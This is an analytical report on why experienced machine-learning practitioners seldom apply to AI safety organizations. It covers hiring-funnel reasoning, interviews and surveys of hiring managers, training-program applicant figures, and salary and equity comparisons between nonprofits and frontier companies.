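# Why experienced machine-learning practitioners rarely apply to AI safety organizations

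## Who counts as an experienced practitioner, and how an explanation can be tested

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its employers attract plenty of students and recent graduates with a background in machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, in which computer systems are trained on data. By most accounts, experienced researchers and engineers rarely apply, although employers badly want them. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, concluded from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 that a lack of senior researchers limits how fast organizations can grow.

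These harms range from criminal misuse of AI models to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some researchers work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Others test what new models can do or devise ways to monitor them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on the technical side of the field in 2025 and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. In a field this small, a few dozen more or fewer veterans would make a visible difference, and demand for them is growing. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require outside experts to evaluate the catastrophic risks of AI models roughly every four months, and finds that too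 few people have the skills to do it.

### Engineers, researchers and academics

An experienced practitioner is a researcher or engineer with several years of professional machine-learning work after training, including professors and senior staff in industry. Other definitions are looser. Arkose, a nonprofit that offered individual advice calls until it closed in 2025, aimed them at "mid-career" people. Its *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* includes PhD students in that group. Doctoral students are still in training and are choosing a first job rather than leaving one, so figures that combine them with practitioners are weaker evidence about practitioners than they seem.

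Industry engineers build and run the software that research depends on. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a mid-2026 job advert from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes research engineers as the people who build systems and tooling, scale up experiments and automate the work around them. The Institute asks for production-quality code and some experience of working with large language models at scale, while earlier work on safety is helpful but not required. *AI safety technical research*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that a hiring manager at the AI company Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library within a few weeks, or fix a very serious bug in one. By these stated criteria, a strong engineer can move into safety work without first becoming a safety researcher.

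Industry researchers decide what to test. At the AI Security Institute, they propose and design experiments, analyze the results and write them up. They also need "research taste", the ability to choose productive questions and avoid dead ends. 80,000 Hours distinguishes contributors, who carry out research, from research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction. The vast majority of leads have a PhD. A research lead probably loses more than an engineer by changing fields, because coding skill is useful in any field, but a sense of which questions are worth a year's work may not fully transfer.

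The academic, usually a professor, also leads research, but teaches and supervises doctoral students as well. Professors can take up a safety problem without changing employer, and 80,000 Hours notes that much relevant university work is not labeled as safety research. One example is interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does. A count of job applications will therefore miss some academics who already do safety research without calling it that.

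How an organization looks for practitioners affects which ones it finds. Arkose made 179 of its 311 calls to people it had emailed because they had papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. Author lists work well for finding professors and researchers who publish, but not engineers who do not, so applying results from such outreach to engineers takes some guesswork.

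### The employers

An AI safety organization is an employer whose main purpose is to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Many are research nonprofits. METR, a typical one, says it develops scientific methods to assess what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. Others are government institutes. The AI Security Institute in London says it is the largest and best funded of these. Its staff get access to several companies' models before release and report their findings to officials and the companies.

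Frontier companies train the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each has safety teams that work on making its own models safe. Their research overlaps heavily with that of the nonprofits, and people move between the two. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains a decision to leave such a team for METR. But a company safety team is not an AI safety organization in the sense just given, since its employer's main business is building AI. The distinction affects how any shortage is measured. When an engineer turns down a nonprofit to join a safety team at Anthropic, the nonprofit loses a potential hire, but the field's headcount does not fall.

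AI companies fill some safety jobs without opening them to outside applicants. MATS Research found that the companies separate research roles, which explore new safety ideas, from implementation roles, which build those ideas into products. Engineers in implementation roles must reduce harmful output without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. This takes senior software skills and familiarity with the company's own systems, so the companies fill these roles largely from their existing engineers. An experienced engineer can therefore move into safety work without applying to anyone outside the company.

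Two communities did much to create the field of AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much AI safety work. The rationalist community formed around the web forum LessWrong, where members developed many of the early arguments about AI risk. Many people in AI safety belong to one or both communities, but an engineer who has spent fifteen years at a software company may never have heard of either.

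### The hiring funnel

Recruiters picture hiring as a funnel: many people enter at the top, and some drop out at every step. SHRM, an American association of human-resources managers, gives the usual steps in SHRM's *Assessing recruitment conversion rates can lead to better hires* as attraction, application, screening, offer and acceptance. People enter this funnel when they reach a careers page, an advert or a referral, which is too late for the present purpose, because the missing practitioners may never get that far. It helps to split attraction into awareness (knowing that the jobs exist) and interest (wanting one), and to merge screening and offer into a single step, selection. The number of hires is then a product:

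hires = suitable practitioners × awareness × interest × application × selection × acceptance

Each rate, which human-resources textbooks call a yield ratio, is the share of people at one step who reach the next. In an example from an eCampusOntario open textbook, a company receives 240 applications. Of those applicants, 120 pass the first screening, 30 take a test, 15 get an interview, five meet executives and one receives an offer. The overall yield of one in 240 is the product of the yields at each step.

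In this example, which uses invented numbers, 10,000 practitioners could do the work. Of these, 80% know about the jobs, 50% of those who know are interested, 20% of those interested apply, employers select 10% of applicants, and 50% of those selected accept. That gives 40 hires. Cutting any one of these rates to a quarter of its value, with the others unchanged, would reduce the number of hires to 10.

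| Invented case | Aware | Interested | Apply | Receive an offer | Start work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 80 | 40 |
| Few know (20%) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Few want the job (12.5%) | 8,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Few apply (5%) | 8,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Employers select few (2.5%) | 8,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 20 | 10 |
| Few accept (12.5%) | 8,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 80 | 10 |

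Every shortage in the table ends with ten hires, and an employer's own records cover only the last three columns. The employer can use those records to identify a problem in selection or acceptance, because 800 people still apply. But it receives the same 200 applications whether practitioners have never heard of the job, know about it and don't want it, or want it and never apply. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from people who did not apply. Even direct outreach leaves some ambiguity. Arkose received replies from 2.3% of the practitioners it invited, and we can learn little from those replies about whether the rest were uninterested or never opened the email.

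Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of hires, whether it starts at 5% or 50%. The lowest rate is therefore not necessarily the bottleneck. Selection has the lowest rate at the starting point above because employers are choosy, which isn't a fault in the process. A rate's importance depends on how far it is below what it could be and how much it would take to raise it.

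The rates are also not independent. A higher salary might raise interest, application and acceptance but lower selection if some of the new applicants care about little besides pay, because employers in this field look for commitment to the mission. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published material on hiring, describes a trade-off across most kinds of job between juniors who share an organization's aims and experienced people who may not. A measure that doubles applications from veterans could therefore increase hires by much less. An employer could also hire more veterans from the same applications by relaxing its requirements.

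### Four tests for a proposed cause

People in the field have offered many explanations for why few experienced practitioners apply, including low pay, insecure funding and cultural distance. Most sound plausible, which makes it harder to tell which are right. A good explanation should pass four tests: the cause is real, it affects experienced people more than newcomers, it differs between employers that attract experienced people and those that don't, and applications change when it changes.

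An explanation of why practitioners stay away must name a real cause. This needs stating because the practitioners who stayed away are best placed to correct a false explanation, and they are seldom part of the discussion. An obstacle that exists only in practitioners' minds can be a real cause, since an exaggerated belief can still keep people from applying. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger describes a widespread feeling that anyone who wants to work on state-of-the-art models has to work in industry. Access varies inside the companies, though, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Better information may be enough where the belief is wrong, but where access really is short, people need models to work with.

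The test compares veterans with newcomers because the question is why veterans in particular rarely apply. For example, 80,000 Hours lists location as a drawback of safety research, since the work is concentrated in a few places, mainly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that this halves an employer's applications from both groups, from 2,000 to 1,000 for students and from 200 to 100 for veterans. Location would then be a real cause, and an employer that removed it would gain 100 experienced applicants. But students would still outnumber veterans ten to one, so location wouldn't explain why veterans are scarce relative to students. That would require evidence that moving deters veterans more, perhaps because more of them have a mortgage or children in school.

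Even a ten-to-one ratio of newcomers to veterans among applicants does not by itself show that veterans are reluctant to apply. Newcomers will outnumber veterans among applicants in almost any field, because every graduating student has to find something to do next, while an engineer with a good job can ignore the market for years. The imbalance will be larger in AI safety because the field runs so many training programs for newcomers. A fairer test compares the share of veteran job-changers who apply to AI safety organizations with the share of job-seeking students who do, or with the share of veterans who move to some other young field. Such data are hard to find, so this test is difficult to apply strictly.

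Comparing employers that attract many experienced applicants with those that attract few can rule out causes they share. The AI Security Institute tells applicants to expect up to six selection stages, from a CV review to an interview with senior leadership. If a frontier company used as many stages and still attracted many experienced applicants, the number of stages would be a poor explanation for why few apply to a nonprofit. This test is better at eliminating causes than at confirming them, because companies and nonprofits differ in pay, fame, computing power and job security all at once, and each difference will correlate with the number of applications even if it has no effect.

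The cleanest evidence on whether pay matters would come from an experiment in which an employer sent practitioners invitations that were identical except for a randomly chosen salary, then counted who applied. Data from a single point in time can't show the effect of pay. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026) reports, citing a Business Insider article, that METR has 35 staff and is still short of people while offering up to $503,000 a year, but we can't tell from this how many people would apply at half the salary. Comparing applications before and after a raise is more informative, provided that there is something unchanged to compare against. If applications from experienced practitioners double both at an employer that raised its pay and at one that did not, the raise does not explain the increase.

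## What the evidence shows about who applies and who is wanted

As early as 2021, Andy Jones wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of great engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic, where Jones worked, and that several other safety groups felt the same. The need was new, because before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the field could do little more than predict how future systems might go wrong. Until then, experiments on a real model required custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, which few people in AI safety had the skills to write. Jones also suspected that many engineers misjudged the jobs, expecting to clean up researchers' prototypes, and so applied for research positions instead and did badly.

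Some of those who replied to Jones wanted the work and couldn't get it. One engineer couldn't move to where the jobs were. Another was raising a child and could only work part time from home. A self-taught web programmer described four frustrating years of trying to get in. A few forum comments can't show how common such cases are, but ever since then the field has had both employers short of staff and willing candidates who can't find a job in it.

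### What employers ask for

MATS Research runs MATS, a paid research fellowship in which newcomers work under an established researcher for about ten weeks. In early 2024 its staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts for 30 minutes to two hours each. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024), which reports the results, sorts researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers understand the research but contribute mainly by managing people and projects.

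| Employer or funder, early 2024 | Highest priority | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organizations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors were in low demand at the small organizations, most of which had formed around one founder's ideas and had no room for someone else's. A professor who wants to bring a research program along is asking for a Connector's job. Most organizations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record, but they weren't looking for one. An industry engineer who could run experiments or manage a team was much closer to what employers wanted. Frontier companies wanted experienced Iterators to clear a backlog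 of experiments, while small organizations wanted some experience but not necessarily a lot.

yams and colleagues thought that Iterators from outside the field might need six months or more of retraining. Amplifiers needed less, and organizations often hired them with little background in AI safety. Too few were arriving from other fields all the same.

By late 2025 employers were giving more weight to seniority. In its 23 interviews that autumn and winter, MATS Research heard that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of supervision suffers. Organizations therefore hired people who needed hardly any supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with a candidate. A hypothetical organization has two research leads who can each supervise five people. Sixty applicants would do good work under supervision and one could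 lead a team. The organization fills its ten places, rejects fifty capable people and still reports a shortage, because hiring one more lead would let it take on five of the fifty.

The interviewees also thought AI coding tools were making experience more valuable. Senior engineers noticed when generated code was badly designed and corrected it, while juniors tended to accept it and build on it until someone had to rewrite it all. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Most technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. If they are right, demand for professors with their own ideas may be rising from its low point in 2024. However, these interviews are a year old, and coding tools change quickly.

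Both MATS studies report impressions rather than counts, and MATS chose whom to interview. It also hasn't formally checked how well the 2024 predictions held up. But MATS mostly trains juniors, so a shortage of supervisors is a slightly awkward finding for it to report, which makes the finding a little more credible.

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke to more than ten hiring managers and heard much the same. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty is finding people who can lead work independently and who care about AI risk. Candidates do not need years of experience in AI safety, and a strong record can come from a long career or from a few impressive projects. Employers want the independence that experience usually brings, so they would also accept it in a 26-year-old.

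A survey by 80,000 Hours gives less support to the idea that AI safety organizations struggle to hire experienced machine-learning practitioners. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports answers from 38 people running leading organizations in the field. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Machine-learning engineers and researchers are not on the list. Barnes adds that candidates don't need ten years of experience, and that for many jobs one to three years plus a course or fellowship can be enough.

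That last finding excludes technical research jobs, so it is weak evidence about experienced machine-learning practitioners. The list of scarce profiles is more relevant, because it omits senior machine-learning staff even though leaders who were desperate for them had a chance to say so. Some respondents may run policy organizations that hire no engineers, and a chief of staff's role resembles an Amplifier's. The newsletter also gives no counts and is meant to encourage job seekers, so it may omit a shortage that only a few respondents mentioned. Even so, the list is a good reason to doubt that experienced machine-learning people are the hardest to hire across the whole field.

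*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek's April 2026 review, agrees with MATS, describing research managers as particularly hard to find and juniors as plentiful. Fellowships alone will produce an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the entire field in 2025. But much of the review's evidence comes from MATS, as Zurek acknowledges, so it adds little independent support. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours also probably spoke to some of the same people, because the field is small.

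### Who applies

None of these studies counted applications. The most useful figure would be the number of applicants in an ordinary hiring round, broken down by years of machine-learning experience. No AI safety organization appears to have published this breakdown, and there seems to be none for Anthropic's fellows program, a research placement at the company, or for BlueDot's courses. Training programs provide the closest substitute, though a poor one.

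MATS has the largest set of figures. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), part of an unsigned admissions analysis, gives totals and education levels for five intakes.

| MATS intake | Completed applications | Doctoral level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 20% |
| 7 | 878 | 24% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 27% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 28% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 8% |

The doctoral share rose for four intakes and then appears to fall sharply, but the fall may not be real, because the education levels for the tenth intake add up to only 75%. If the missing quarter were all doctoral, the share would be 33%. The analysis also describes the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree as growing, although its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The figures for the first four intakes are the safest to use, and they put roughly a fifth to a quarter of applicants at doctoral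 level. Even these figures don't measure experience, since they include someone who finished a doctorate last month but not an engineer with a bachelor's degree and fifteen years at Google.

The growth in applications is also less impressive than it looks, because many people apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about 26% of applicants to the tenth intake had applied before. That still leaves about 1,630 first-time applicants for about 120 places.

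We know more about the people MATS admits. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that the median age of its fellows was 27. About 20% had no bachelor's degree and about 15% already had a PhD. The oldest fellow in a recent intake was between 55 and 60, so MATS does admit older people, but the typical fellow is near the start of a career.

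ARENA, a London course that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, received about 370 applications for January 2026 and ended up with 29 participants. ARENA reports that seven were software engineers, seven were current or recent doctoral students, six were students at a lower level and three were already AI safety researchers. It describes a large proportion of the group as mid-career software engineers, but the seven engineers could have had as little as a year of professional experience, and the vast majority of participants were between their mid-twenties and early thirties. Most were probably not experienced practitioners by the definition used here, and the software engineers had not necessarily worked in machine learning.

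ARENA advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety discussion groups and on its own mailing list to reach people who already knew something about the field. Practitioners who had never heard of AI safety were unlikely to see the advert, so their absence doesn't show that they weren't interested.

The larger problem with all these figures is that they come from training programs, which are meant for people who need training. A senior engineer who can already run large experiments has little reason to give up a salary for a ten-week placement and may apply directly to an employer. We would therefore expect few veterans at MATS or ARENA even if many were applying to nonprofits and being turned away. The programs' records show that young people are keen on AI safety, but they are much weaker evidence of a lack of interest among older people.

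### Four different shortages

A hiring manager who says that experienced people are hard to find could mean that few apply, that few applicants are good enough, that few get hired, or that employers advertise few senior jobs. These can all be true at once, but each has different evidence and a different remedy. For example, advertising more widely would bring in more applicants but wouldn't increase the number of senior jobs.

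The claim that few experienced practitioners apply has the least direct evidence. It rests on what hiring managers say and on the contrast between the senior people they ask for and the young people in training programs. Managers see their own applications, and so many of them probably wouldn't complain if many suitable veterans were applying. But they tend to describe the applicants they wish they had, and we rarely learn how many experienced people they rejected.

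Kidd's account in The Cognitive Revolution is mostly about applicant quality. Hiring managers tell MATS that they have money and a clear need, but that applicants don't meet their bar. Because teams are growing fast, a new hire has to be worth the extra management and soon be able to lead. Kidd mentions one person on an Anthropic safety team with 18 direct reports. A manager with that many reports has little time to teach anyone, so a candidate who would have been a good hire in a slower-growing organization falls short.

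MATS's offer rate depends partly on applicants' quality and partly on the number of places, so a rejection may not reflect quality alone. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 intake, 804 reached the stage at which research groups review candidates, and 189 made it onto at least one group's ranked list. MATS made offers to 126 of them, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list because it had no immediate place for them.

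Applications are also poor predictors of who will do well. MATS (2026) compared earlier fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. Across three intakes, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The comparison covers only people MATS admitted, so the link looks weaker than it would across all applicants. Even allowing for that, some rejected applicants would probably have done good work.

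The field almost certainly hires few experienced people, because it hires few people of any kind. Its technical workforce grew by a net of only about 100 people a year between 2022 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published how many of those were experienced. Hiring is limited by more than money and applicants. MATS Research found that internal headcount rules kept some larger organizations from growing, even though they had room to. People who move into safety work from within a frontier company never appear as applicants.

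One count of vacancies found many senior jobs, which is evidence against the remaining possible explanation, that few exist to apply for. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) collected 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organizations directly from their hiring systems on June 17, 2026. It classed 46% as explicitly senior and 6% as open to people early in their careers. Only 11 of the 69 stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum among those was four.

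The count is anonymous and has not been independently confirmed, so it is only a lead. The senior titles include chief of staff, director and head of department, and many such jobs have nothing to do with machine learning. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers three years of vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, found that leadership jobs mostly called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy. Research and technical skills were not very important in them. Even an accurate count of senior titles could therefore include few jobs for a veteran machine-learning engineer.

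Jobs without a senior title can also suit experienced people. The AI Security Institute's advert for a "Research Engineer/Research Scientist" doesn't mention seniority in its title, but an experienced engineer would fit the job well. About half of the 69 vacancies had neither a senior nor a junior marker, and the number of jobs that suit veterans probably depends on how many of these do. Someone would have to read each advert to find out, and the count would still leave out senior jobs that employers fill through personal contacts.

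### The case that employers were turning good people away

In 2023 the founder of a new safety research organization made nearly the opposite complaint to the one employers make now. Partway through its first hiring round, the organization had far more good candidates than it could take, enough to staff several other organizations. Many could have joined a leading software company, and some already worked at one. The founder guessed that capable people outnumbered places across the field by between two and twenty to one, which would mean the field needed more organizations rather than more applicants. The low figure counted only people who would be useful within a month, and the high one included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

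The founder who made the estimate admitted that it had no solid method behind it, and had an obvious reason to favor new organizations. But the estimate was based on real applications, unlike most claims about this subject. It also included a group that applicant counts miss: people at technology companies who worried about AI and would have joined a safety organization if there had been a suitable job, but would not risk working alone on a grant.

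Circumstances have since changed. Kidd describes organizations with money to spend, some of them doubling in size each year. The remaining disagreement is about training. If people who need six months of mentoring count as above the bar, the field has been rejecting good candidates all along, and the shortage of leaders is partly the result of employers' reluctance to develop them. If only people who can lead from the start count, the shortage is real. The founder pointed out that employers in most industries expect new staff to contribute little in their first months and treat the cost as an investment. AI safety organizations answer that they can't spare the supervisors. With 18 people reporting to one manager, that is reasonable, at least in the short run.

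Most of the people who need mentoring are young, so neither side of this argument is mainly about experienced practitioners. But the founder's account makes it harder to believe that experienced people simply weren't interested, since at least some of them applied and were rejected.

### How many applicants would be enough

A small field will always attract a tiny share of a large profession, so a low application rate doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 experienced machine-learning practitioners, that 10,000 of them change jobs each year, and that 1% of those job-changers apply to AI safety organizations. That would be 100 applicants. The field adds about 100 technical jobs each year, and if a third of them suited experienced practitioners, there would be about three experienced applicants for each.

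Whether three applicants per job is enough depends on how many of them could do the job and would take it. If a third met both conditions, employers would have just enough people to fill the jobs, with no choice between them. If only a tenth did, most of the jobs would stay empty and managers would complain as they do now. The other 9,900 job-changers matter only if some of them could be persuaded to apply.

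The objection does rule out some common arguments for the premise, such as the point that only a handful of the thousands of researchers who attend the main machine-learning conferences move into AI safety. The same is probably true of machine learning for weather forecasting or drug discovery. Nobody seems to have compared AI safety with another young field to see whether experienced practitioners avoid AI safety in particular.

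AI safety employers very likely want more people who can lead technical work without supervision (about 90% confidence). Probably too few experienced machine-learning practitioners apply to meet that demand, but confidence is lower, perhaps 75%, because the evidence comes from hiring managers' accounts and from programs that veterans have little reason to join. Experienced people may be more reluctant to enter AI safety than other small, young fields, but the odds of this are not much better than even.

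## The pay gap with industry

If experienced practitioners are reluctant to work in AI safety, the obvious explanation is money. The argument has three premises:

1. AI safety nonprofits pay experienced practitioners much less than industry does.
2. Practitioners know this.
3. The difference matters enough to stop them applying.

Conclusion: if nonprofits closed the gap, more experienced practitioners would apply.

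The argument applies only to people who already know about the jobs. The best evidence for its first premise comes from employers' job adverts, and that evidence is weaker than it would have been a few years ago.

### Salaries

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, offers senior research engineers $150,000 to $250,000 a year, and possibly more for exceptional candidates. Some smaller organizations pay less. Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, advertised contractor roles at $50 to $100 an hour in January 2026.

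Other American nonprofits pay far more. METR (2026) offers technical staff a base salary of up to $503,116 and is open to a "much higher" salary for very experienced and exceptional researchers. Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* lists a similar maximum for work on tools that help people understand AI systems. The highest range is at Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI and advises companies and governments about them. It pays researchers $350,000 to $850,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*. Anthropic's *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* (2026), an advert for a job building an AI scientist, lists the same range.

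Salaries in London are lower. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert lists five pay levels, the highest £145,000. The Institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. Base salary is about half of the total at the top level, so the contribution there is worth about £21,600. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users, offers up to £200,000 in its *Research Scientist / Engineer* advert.

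Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) advertise safety jobs at frontier companies. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Search and Knowledge Post-Training* advertises work on how well the company's models search for information.

| Employer | Job | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Research engineer or scientist | $80,000–160,000 |
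| FAR.AI | Senior research engineer | $150,000–250,000 |
| Transluce | Research engineer or scientist | $250,000–500,000 |
| METR | Technical staff | $285,548–503,116 |
| Redwood Research | Empirical researcher | $350,000–850,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Research engineer or scientist | £65,000–145,000 |
| Apollo Research | Research engineer or scientist | £100,000–200,000 |
| OpenAI | Safety researcher | $295,000–445,000 |
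| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Search researcher | $500,000–850,000 |

On salary alone, the best-paying nonprofits roughly match the companies' safety teams. METR advertises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and the table supports this. But there are few such jobs. 80,000 Hours lists Redwood as having at most ten employees, and published salary ranges don't show how many people earn near the top.

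Practitioners may not know how much nonprofits now pay. Redwood Research once advertised typical pay of $100,000 to $170,000, and an engineer who last checked then would now underestimate pay by a factor of about four. No survey appears to have asked practitioners what they think nonprofits pay. If most of them have old figures in mind, advertising current pay would be much cheaper than raising it again.

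### Shares, and the trouble with averages

The companies' advantage is in total compensation, which includes salary, bonus and the value of shares granted each year. A nonprofit has no owners, so it can't grant shares. In a general advert from 2023, METR described its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area "excluding equity", but equity is a large part of many engineers' pay. FAR.AI warns applicants for its *Research Lead* (2026) job that the role would suit them poorly if they need equity in a fast-growing startup.

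OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That is far more than nonprofits pay, but the average is a poor guide to what OpenAI would offer a typical new engineer. With about 4,000 staff, it implies a total of $6 billion. If 100 stars received $20 million each, the other 3,900 people would average about $1 million, and most of them would probably get less than that because their grants would vary widely too. Fore also thinks the grants are mainly meant to keep existing staff from leaving, and a newcomer wouldn't receive those retention grants. The figure also depends on how investors valued OpenAI, which is a private company.

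In Fore's article, Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said that research scientists at a well-established startup could receive grants of $2 million to $4 million. Spread over the usual four years, that is $500,000 to $1 million a year.

Top AI researchers' pay looks out of proportion to any plausible difference in skill. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that AI researchers earn from around $50,000 to over $30 million a year, and explains how small differences in ability could produce that gap. It applies the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", which requires that one person's work can reach a big market and that several less able people can't replace one very able person. A famous singer meets both conditions, but a plumber can only fix one sink at a time, so even the best plumber in town can't earn a hundred times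 the average.

AI research also meets both conditions. A handful of models serve nearly a billion ChatGPT users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Companies also have too little computing power to try every idea. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at once, where a very good researcher learns something useful from two of them and a star learns from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they learn from the same two. If the third insight is worth $100 million to the company (an assumed figure), it can pay the star tens of millions more than a colleague and still profit.

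Competition raises pay further, because a company that believes it is racing for an enormous prize will spend a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. Top researchers also earn more because they know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and because many of them manage teams.

METR couldn't match these packages even if the star's third insight were just as useful to it, because it doesn't have a billion users to sell the improvement to. However, if large gaps in pay reflect small gaps in ability, a researcher who earns $1 million may be nearly as good as one who earns $30 million. Nonprofits can therefore ignore the largest packages for most purposes, but they still need to compete for ordinary senior people, who are already expensive.

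### Vesting and the Anthropic listing

Employees who receive a grant of shares usually come to own them gradually, which is called vesting. Under a common arrangement, a quarter of the grant vests after one year and the rest in small installments over the next three. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. For someone already in industry, the cost of moving to a nonprofit therefore includes any unvested shares, and this cost changes with the share price.

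Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) cites an estimate that the company's roughly 5,300 employees together held $232 billion of equity. That is about $44 million each. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) also puts the average above $40 million.

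Average wealth at Anthropic is again misleading. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that 600 early employees held more than $100 million each and up to 2,800 people held more than $10 million, which would leave nearly half the staff with less than $10 million. Much of the wealth came from options to buy shares at a fixed price, averaging $2.91. An engineer who joins Anthropic today receives shares at today's price and has missed the earlier rise in price.

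The listing can make it harder or easier for current employees to leave. An engineer who received 40,000 shares two years ago, vesting evenly over four years, would still have 20,000 unvested. Cameron reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. The engineer's unvested shares would have been worth $1.66 million at the offer price, $2.23 million when trading opened and $1.94 million at the close. The cost of quitting would have fallen by nearly $300,000 within a day, without any change in the job. If the price later settled at half the offer price, the engineer would lose $830,000 by leaving. At twice the offer price, the loss would be about $3.3 million.

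The 20,000 vested shares have the opposite effect, because the engineer keeps them after leaving. Selling them at the offer price would raise $1.66 million before tax, enough to make up for a nonprofit's lower salary for several years. Companies usually make staff wait months after a listing to sell, but Märkische Oderzeitung's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can sell part of their holdings immediately.

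On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many employees would now leave. It is too early to tell. People with valuable unvested shares have a reason to wait, so any departures are likely to be spread over years, and new grants could delay them further. Those who leave may also prefer to start a company or stop working.

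### Four years at a nonprofit and at a company

Suppose a senior engineer has offers from FAR.AI, METR, Redwood and Anthropic's alignment team, and compares the pay over four years, long enough for one full share grant to vest. Each salary stays at the midpoint of its advertised range. Anthropic also offers $2 million in shares, the bottom of Tully's range, and these vest evenly at a constant price. The figures ignore tax, bonuses, pension contributions and the risk that a job ends early.

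| Offer | Salary over four years | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $0.8 million | None | $0.8 million |
| METR | $1.6 million | None | $1.6 million |
| Redwood Research | $2.4 million | None | $2.4 million |
| Anthropic, alignment | $1.7 million | $2.0 million | $3.7 million |

Choosing METR over Anthropic would cost this engineer $2.1 million, and choosing FAR.AI would cost $2.9 million. Redwood's offer is closer, and would match Anthropic's if Anthropic's shares lost about 65% of their value. If the shares doubled, the Anthropic offer would be worth $5.7 million, more than twice Redwood's. The Anthropic job is also a safety job, so the engineer can earn industry pay without leaving the field.

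Most experienced engineers don't have an offer from Anthropic, though. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year in total at an ordinary software company makes $1.2 million over four years, and METR would pay nearly a third more. The pay gap is therefore largest for people whom a frontier company already employs or would hire, and these include many of the people nonprofits most want. For many others, the gap depends on the nonprofit.

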